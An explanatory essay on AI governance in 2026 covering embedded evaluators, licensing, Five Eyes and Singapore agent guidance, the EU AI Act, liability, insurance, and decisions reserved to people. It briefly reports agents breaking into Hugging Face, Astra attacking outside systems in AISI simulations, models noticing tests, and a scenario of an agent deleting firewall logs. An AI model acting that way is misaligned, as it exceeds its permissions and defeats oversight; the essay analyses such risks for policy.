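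### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, external auditors and board oversight. It is voluntary and not enforceable in court, so it can't block a model's release. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance.

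Anthropic had promised earlier that month to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company for an extended period with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Someone who receives a finished model for a month can measure what it does, but an embedded evaluator can also watch training, read incident records and ask staff what worries them. At OpenAI, an embedded evaluator might have told the leaders who handled the next incident about the warning signs of late May, but only if the evaluator had known what to ask.

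Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving employee-level access to a team from METR. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise in public without revealing what they cover.

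METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions. Just before the announcement, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish.

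OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement doesn't give them the employee-level access Altman had pledged. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention the earlier, stronger promise.

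Keeping evaluators independent is also difficult. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic already runs a joint business group with another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and will pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

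Financial auditing gives good reason to worry about auditors who have other financial ties to the companies they audit. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts, and in 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Accenture may do careful work, but outsiders have less reason to believe a favourable report from a firm that also earns money from the product it audits.

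The company being evaluated can also end the arrangement. METR could report that a model is too dangerous to release, and Anthropic could release it anyway, though the report might embarrass the company or prompt a regulator to act.

| Body or rule | See | Test | Publish | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | If the developer agrees | Cyber capability, for up to 30 days | The tests are classified | No |
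| CAISSI | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Not since June 2026 | No |
| UK AISI | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Yes | No |
| European Commission | Can require it | Can require it | Some; trade secrets stay confidential | Not in advance; can order withdrawal |
| California SB 53, with similar frameworks in New York and Illinois | Disclosures to the state | Not a general state power | Developers must publish their frameworks | No |
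| SB 813, as introduced | Private certifiers | Private certifiers | Certificates | No |
| AB 1405 | Oversees auditors only | No | A register of auditors | No |
| Australian proposal | Mandatory incident reports | Mandatory evaluation | Developers would publish frameworks | No approval step announced |
| White House accord | External auditors | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | No |
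| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems | Yes | Yes, with redactions | No |

### The case for requiring a licence

Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before releasing a model. The argument for one runs as follows.

1. Some models could do severe harm to people who never chose to use them.
2. Fines, lawsuits and withdrawals would come too late to prevent it.
3. Competition pushes developers to release models they aren't sure about.
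4. An outside body can tell beforehand which models are safe enough.
5. That body would use its power competently and honestly.

The events of 2026 support the first claim, at least for cyberattacks. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that was still in testing, so a licence for releases alone wouldn't have prevented the break-in. To cover such cases, licensing would have to extend to internal use and perhaps training, which would make it much more intrusive.

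The second claim holds for stolen data and published weights, since nobody can recall either. It is weaker for a hosted model that makes clerical mistakes, because the developer can correct the model and customers can claim compensation. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause gives the third claim some support, although both big developers have also held models back voluntarily.

Most of the doubt concerns the fourth claim. Tests can more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. If the licensing body can't distinguish good models from bad ones, it will either approve nearly everything or refuse models without good evidence. A licence might then do harm by persuading customers that somebody had checked the model. Advocates could reply that the developer has the same imperfect evidence and a stronger motive to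 read it generously. I find that reply persuasive for a few specific dangers, but it doesn't show that the evidence is good enough to judge every release.

### The comparison with drug approval

Medicines are the usual model for licensing. In the US, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company has to supply the evidence, usually from trials that start with a few people and grow. In 1960, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide because she thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, but few in the US. The burden of proof was on the manufacturer, so Kelsey didn't have to prove that thalidomide was dangerous.

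The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults at a given dose, but a general-purpose model has no single stated use. The same model may pay invoices, tutor children and repair software, and an error rate that is harmless in one job could be ruinous in another. If a regulator listed 1,000 uses and required 1,200 trials of each, computers could run the 1.2 million trials quickly enough, but people would have to write them and know the right answers. Customers would also soon find many uses that were not on the list.

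Doctors in the US may prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the FDA never assessed. This works fairly well because a trained doctor, who can lose her licence, judges whether the drug suits the patient. Almost every use of a general-purpose model is like such a prescription, but the deployer who judges whether the model is suitable has no comparable training. A drug also stays the same after its trial, whereas a deployer can give a model new tools at any time.

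A licence could instead concern a specific danger, such as a model's ability to break into a well-defended network. A model that lacks this skill lacks it whether it is tutoring or paying invoices, so a regulator could test for it without listing every use. However, GPT-6.2 Astra has already defeated Zero Energy, so the best models may fail such a test. The regulator would then have to decide whether the developer's safeguards and choice of customers were good enough, and keep checking them after release.

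American car regulation offers a middle course. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the regulator tests some of them and can order a recall. The Commission's powers over AI models are closer to this system than to drug approval. The car approach suits products whose faults show up gradually and that the maker can still correct or withdraw after release. A hosted model fits that description far better than one whose weights have been published.

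### Objections to licensing

One objection is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises or the politicians above it. The American centre shows how this could happen. In April 2026, the White House forced out the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times article. An official who could refuse licences could do much more damage in such a feud than one who can only write reports. Supporters of licensing can answer that the law could require published reasons, allow court appeals and protect the agency's head from dismissal. Those protections would reduce the danger, but a country that can't keep its testing centre independent should probably fix that problem before letting the centre refuse licences.

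Another drawback of review is delay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, so a 90-day review would have lasted longer than the gap between them. Security teams would wait for better tools while attackers used whatever they had. Critics of the FDA similarly argue that a regulator has more to fear from approving a drug too soon than too late, because patients harmed by a bad drug are easy to identify, while those who die waiting for a good one rarely are. To reduce the delay, a review can overlap with the months in which a developer tests and uses a model internally, and defenders can receive the model early, as the executive order allows. A deadline would also help, provided that the regulator could still refuse approval if the developer hadn't supplied the evidence.

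Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are harder to control because users can remove the safeguards and a licence has little effect once copies have spread. There is a stronger case for checking them before publication, because a regulator cannot act afterwards. Mistakenly refusing publication also does more harm, since researchers and small companies rely on these models. The regulator can do nothing about weights published anonymously.

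Foreign developers can ignore a national licence unless they want something from the country that issues it. Australia's approach is to apply its rules to every frontier company that wants to operate there. That gives it leverage over OpenAI, which has Australian customers, but a company could leave a small market to avoid an expensive rule. The European market is harder to give up. Shared testing through the network of safety institutes would lower the cost of complying with several countries' rules, though the dispute over AISI's access shows that one government can obstruct it. Licensing can't restrain a hostile developer with no customers in the country, so a hospital still needs narrow credentials and good defences against that threat.

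### From a tested model to a trusted agent

Suppose AISI tests a model thoroughly and finds nothing alarming. A company then wants to know whether it can let its procurement agent, which runs on that model, pay suppliers up to $2,000 without approval. The company's safety case makes three claims, and the test is much more relevant to some than to others.

Testing the model can't support the claim that the bank refuses forbidden payments, because that depends on the bank's software. A test of whether the model tries to get around restrictions is relevant to the claim that the agent can't change its own limits, but whether it can depends mostly on which permissions the company has granted. The remaining claim, that fewer than 1 payment in 400 will be wrong, is about this company's invoices, which AISI has never seen. A good result from a government test therefore can't justify the $2,000 cap.

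A bad result can still be a reason to lower the cap or withhold it. Deployers could also use test results much like the contraindications on a drug label, which list the conditions in which a patient shouldn't take the drug. In AISI's simulations, for example, Astra attacked outside systems when it was stuck on a task and had internet access. It did so far less often when its instructions about scope were clearer. A company can add such instructions and remove internet access without repeating the experiment.

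Testing each model once on behalf of everyone also makes sense because many agents run on the same few models. A fault in one model could cause the same bad payment at a thousand companies, each of which might see it too rarely to notice a pattern. Searching for that fault takes resources that a public institute has and a company using an agent to buy stationery doesn't.

Deployers can use test findings only if the tester publishes the score along with the model's version, its tools and instructions, and whether the safeguards were on. An NSA assessment that stays classified could help the government decide how to protect its own networks, but a finance director couldn't use it to decide which permission to withhold from a model.

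## Rules for organisations that use agents, and decisions reserved to people

Once a developer has released a model, the organisation that deploys it decides what it can access. One company might use a model to sort its post, while another gives the same model a bank login. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that deployers "in practice control what agents can do" and should face as much regulatory scrutiny as developers. So far, governments have mostly given deployers advice rather than rules.

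### The Five Eyes guidance

The strictest advice comes from May 2026 guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the other Five Eyes countries. The guidance says organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive process needs an agent, since the organisation might be able to simplify or drop the process instead.

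For a company that goes ahead with a procurement agent, the main recommendations are these:

- Deploy it in phases, widening its access and autonomy step by step, and narrow them again after failures.
- Prohibit it from changing its own privileges, and put an expiry time on anything it delegates.
- Have the system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval, instead of leaving this to the agent.
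- Keep it from writing to its own logs, and hold any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it.

The rule about privileges protects all the other limits, because an agent that can raise its own payment cap isn't bound by it. The rule about logs addresses another of the guidance's invented scenarios, in which an organisation lets an agent write to any file so that it can install security patches. An insider from outside the IT department asks the agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting the evidence of whatever the insider had done.

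The agencies open the guidance by observing that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". This is hard to reconcile with using agents only for low-risk tasks. Part of the conflict disappears if risk depends on the task and not on the industry, since an agent that summarises maintenance reports for a power company may be harmless. But a mission-critical task isn't low-risk in any industry. The agencies also recommend that a person approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if organisations never gave agents high-stakes work. They seem to be advising both organisations that can still keep agents out of such work and organisations that already use them for it.

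The guidance leaves a finance director unsure whether to let an agent make payments. The strict advice seems to rule this out, because the company may never recover the money. A $2,000 cap might make the task low-risk, but the guidance gives no figure. It sensibly tells organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but nobody checks whether they do.

### Singapore's framework and the Singapore Consensus

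Singapore announced its own framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the country's infocomm regulator. IMDA lists factors that make a use riskier, such as access to outside systems and actions that are hard to reverse, and lets the organisation decide whether the risk left after safeguards is tolerable. It doesn't confine agents to low-risk tasks, as the Five Eyes agencies do.

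The framework also adopts the rule of thumb that people can't pass on permissions they lack, so a clerk who may approve only $500 couldn't set the procurement agent's cap at $2,000. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions for which organisations should consider requiring approval. The capped agent would fit a looser arrangement that IMDA describes elsewhere, in which a person approves only payments above a set amount.

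In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a Singapore software company, replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. It sorted the requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a repair, which an engineer has to approve. It takes no part in the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A reviewer audits a sample of the automated decisions every two weeks.

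Dayos puts password resets and access requests in the automated group because it considers them fully reversible. They seem less reversible than that. The company can cancel a password it reset for an impostor, but it can't retrieve what the impostor copied in the meantime, and two weeks is a long time to wait for an audit.

By default, MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, restricts any agent built into a vendor's product to that product. This is a useful precaution because a vendor could add an agent in a software update, and the agent would otherwise gain authority that the customer never decided to grant.

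The Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, applies least privilege more strictly than IMDA does. IMDA allows an agent's permissions to depend on its role, so a procurement agent might hold payment access all week. The Consensus ties permissions to the current task and adjusts them as the task changes, so the agent would have payment access only while it was paying a bill. It also has the agent's developer build checks that run before each tool call, the deployer decide what is in scope and when the agent must ask for permission again, and the cloud provider supply an isolated place for the agent to run.

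The two documents agree on most other points, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because IMDA staff sat on the committee and secretariat behind the Consensus. Advice from China's industry ministry, which Bengio and colleagues also cite, is stronger evidence. The ministry recommends least privilege and says agents shouldn't have administrator privileges at all.

None of this advice is legally binding. Bengio and colleagues write that least privilege is "not yet an enforceable regulation". Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says that following Singapore's framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company therefore breaks no rule by ignoring the advice, but if something goes wrong, a court might use the framework to judge what a careful company would have done.

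### What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

The EU's AI Act binds deployers only for certain uses. Its Annex III lists the areas, which include employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Commission says a system counts as high-risk if it falls into one of the listed use cases.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be built so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

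Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system. The deployer has to

- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell workers before using the system on them, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them.

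Neither article specifies which credentials an agent may hold. An employer could give an agent access to every personnel file and still meet these particular duties, provided a trained person was watching. The Act is therefore closer to the approval requirement than to least privilege, and shares the weaknesses experiments have found in human approval.

Employers also have more time to comply than they expected. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to apply. The National Law Review reports that the law moved the date for stand-alone systems in the listed areas to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, which contains Articles 14 and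 26.

### A general-purpose agent with a high-risk task

An agent's legal status can change with its task. Buying stationery is not among the uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, but a company with a capable agent will be tempted to give it other work, which may be listed.

| Task for the same agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay stationery suppliers | No | Purchasing isn't a listed use |
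| Put job applicants' CVs into a standard format | Probably not | The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks, unless the system profiles people |
| Rank the applicants | Yes | Recruitment is listed |
| Decide whether a customer may buy on credit | Yes, if the customer is a person | Assessing individuals' creditworthiness is listed |
| Recommend which warehouse workers to dismiss | Yes | Ending employment is listed |

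Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, one of the general principles in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas says this purpose is determined by what the provider states in its instructions, technical documentation and promotional material. If a vendor advertises its agent as a recruiter, the agent is high-risk from the start. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, adds that a vendor can't avoid this classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its marketing.

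Under Article 25, a customer that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use the vendor never intended becomes the system's provider. It then takes on the provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The customer may struggle to carry out these duties because it can't see inside the model. The vendor normally has to help, unless it clearly said that customers mustn't turn its product into a high-risk system.

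A general-purpose agent usually falls under the rules once somebody gives it a high-risk task, even if a person approves its recommendations. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's view is that human involvement can't change what a system is used for, and that oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that the draft guidelines also cover agentic systems. The draft treats agents working toward one high-risk decision as a single system, so an organisation can't avoid the rules by splitting a hiring decision among several agents.

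A harder case arises when the agent takes on a high-risk task that nobody assigned. Suppose a manager asks a purchasing agent to reduce warehouse costs, and it compares the workers' output and recommends dismissing two of them. Neither the vendor nor the manager intended an employment decision. A rule based on intended purpose works poorly when the agent chooses its own steps. The company can avoid the problem by applying ordinary least privilege and not giving the agent access to personnel records.

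### Procurement terms

A customer can also set limits in the contract, before granting any access. The US government's April 2025 memorandum on how federal agencies buy AI, M-25-22, requires contracts to prohibit vendors from using an agency's non-public data to train commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent.

IMDA advises companies to ask vendors for narrowly scoped keys, a separate identity for each agent and a log of its tool calls. If the vendor can't provide them, the company can choose another product or keep the agent away from sensitive data. But most customers lack the bargaining power to get a large developer to rewrite its terms, so contracts work best for governments and very big companies.

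### Liability

The risk of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful even where no regulator is watching. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, and employers rejected him each time. He sued Workday for discrimination, and Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which could make it their legal agent.

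That ruling showed that a vendor can be liable when a customer delegates a function to it, though it didn't decide whether the software had discriminated. The risk of liability gives both companies a reason to test the software, but many rejected applicants never learn that software was involved. Liability would work better for the procurement agent, since a supplier will notice if it hasn't been paid.

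### Insurance

An insurer has a financial reason to examine an agent before anything goes wrong. In 2025, Armilla began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by failing AI tools. It assesses a model first, and the policy can pay if performance later drops well below the level measured in that assessment. If a chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time at first and later only 85%, the customer might have a claim.

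Insurers can also charge more for agents with more authority. Suppose the procurement agent makes 12,000 payments a year and gets 1 in 400 wrong, or 30 a year. If each wrong payment loses the maximum amount, the premium would have to cover $60,000 a year with the $2,000 cap and $1.2 million a year if the agent could pay up to $40,000 at a time. A finance director who ignored the security team's advice might respond to that difference.

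These sums are only as accurate as the error rate used to calculate them, and Bengio and colleagues describe methods for pricing agents' failures as "still nascent". Insurers also need customers' losses to be largely independent, but many agents run on the same few models, so one faulty update could lead a large share of customers to claim at once. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from ordinary business policies, which at least makes it clear that the company carries the risk itself.

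### Reasons for never delegating a decision

Some people hold that certain decisions should always be made by a person, no matter what limits, contracts or insurance apply to the AI system. This view is stricter than the authority ladder or any other form of staged trust, in which enough evidence could eventually justify giving the system more authority.

The most common reason for reserving decisions to people is the risk of error. A machine may make a mistake that nobody can reverse, or one that no person would make. This is a strong reason to withhold authority today, but it would no longer apply if the machine became reliably better than people.

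Others object that nobody would be accountable, since software can't be fired or imprisoned. The law could hold a commander or manager responsible for the software's decisions, but that would be fair only if she could have foreseen or prevented them.

The remaining reason is that someone about to lose her job, for example, may be entitled to a decision by a person who can listen to her, understand what the job means to her and change his mind. If so, leaving the decision to a machine would wrong her even if the machine were right more often, much as a court would wrong a guilty man by convicting him without a trial.

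### Nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a joint political statement without a treaty or any means of verification.

The objection to letting a machine order a nuclear launch rests almost entirely on the risk of error. After a nuclear war, it would matter little whom the survivors could punish, and the millions of people killed would have had no hearing whether a president or a program gave the order. A sufficiently reliable machine could therefore overcome the objection in principle, but nobody could show that it was reliable enough. Showing with 95% confidence that a system would launch in fewer than one in a million false alarms takes about three million trials without a wrongful launch. Engineers could simulate that many false alarms, but they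 couldn't know whether the simulations included the kind that would cause the system to launch in real use.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. He was right, and the satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. This one case doesn't prove that people judge such warnings better than automated systems do, since another officer might have passed the warning on.

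Keeping the decision with a person may also achieve less than it seems to. A president with a few minutes to decide depends on the warning system, and if software produces a convincing false warning, the president may only confirm it. The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US went further and promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

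### Autonomous weapons

US policy on autonomous weapons reserves much less to people. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department revised in January 2023, applies to weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use in the field. Some defensive systems that people supervise are exempt, since a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile.

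The limits of that policy became the subject of a public dispute in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei said current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons, though he accepted that the weapons might one day prove important for national defence. The Pentagon said it didn't want to use the models in these ways, but that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations it could carry out. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

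The Pentagon had a good point about who should make military policy, since voters can remove a government but not a software company's chief executive. But "lawful" was a weak assurance in this case, because Directive 3000.09 is the department's own policy, which it can change. The dispute also shows that a powerful enough customer can use procurement terms to remove limits as well as impose them.

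The historical record doesn't show whether people or machines make fewer mistakes with weapons. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado as an enemy missile. The operators had about a minute to decide. They trusted the system and fired, killing both airmen. People made the decision to fire in both cases, so a rule requiring a human decision would not have changed either outcome.

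### Dismissing workers

California's legislature passed a bill in September 2025 to limit how employers use automated systems to dismiss workers, but the governor vetoed it. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

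Accountability is a weaker reason to reserve dismissals to people than it is for weapons, because the employer is liable for an unlawful dismissal whether a person or software made the decision. Error matters, but a tribunal can often remedy it by ordering compensation or reinstatement. The strongest reason is the worker's own claim to a human decision. If software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because her output fell by a third in October, she could tell a manager that her scanner had been broken for two weeks.

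A machine could perhaps consider that explanation too, and some workers might prefer it to a manager who dislikes them. Article 22 partly allows for this by letting an organisation decide automatically if the person explicitly consents, if a contract between them makes it necessary, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. An affected person can sometimes give up a right that belongs to her. The same reasoning wouldn't work for nuclear weapons, because nobody can consent on behalf of everyone else who might die.

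Article 22 protects individuals, so a stationery company couldn't use it if the procurement agent dropped the company as a supplier. A self-employed cleaner who relied on her contract for most of her income might be able to.

### When the human decision is only nominal

The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an employer can have somebody click "approve" and say that a person decided. Courts have begun to look past such formal approval. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

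A law can also specify what the reviewer must do. When an employer relied mainly on software to dismiss someone, California's vetoed bill would have required a human reviewer to gather other relevant information, such as personnel files and supervisors' evaluations. Such a review is much harder to fake than a signature, and it might have uncovered the broken scanner. It also takes the employer hours for each case, which seems reasonable for a dismissal but not for a £312 invoice.

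The other objection to reserving decisions for people is that real human review can make the results worse. Suppose software gets 10 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A careful reviewer corrects 6 of them but also overrules 2% of the 990 correct ones, or about 20. The number of wrong decisions rises from 10 to about 24.

Whether that is acceptable depends on which mistakes she adds. If the decisions are dismissals and all her mistakes are in the workers' favour, 6 workers keep jobs they should not lose, and the company has to keep 20 others whom it had good reason to dismiss. Many people would accept that. If she is deciding whether to fire at incoming missiles, 20 wrong decisions to hold fire could sink the ship.

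A rule can therefore reserve only the more harmful choice for people. An employer could let software clear a worker of suspicion without a person's approval, but require a person to investigate before the worker is dismissed. The procurement agent could stop a doubtful payment on its own, as long as someone makes sure honest suppliers still get paid.
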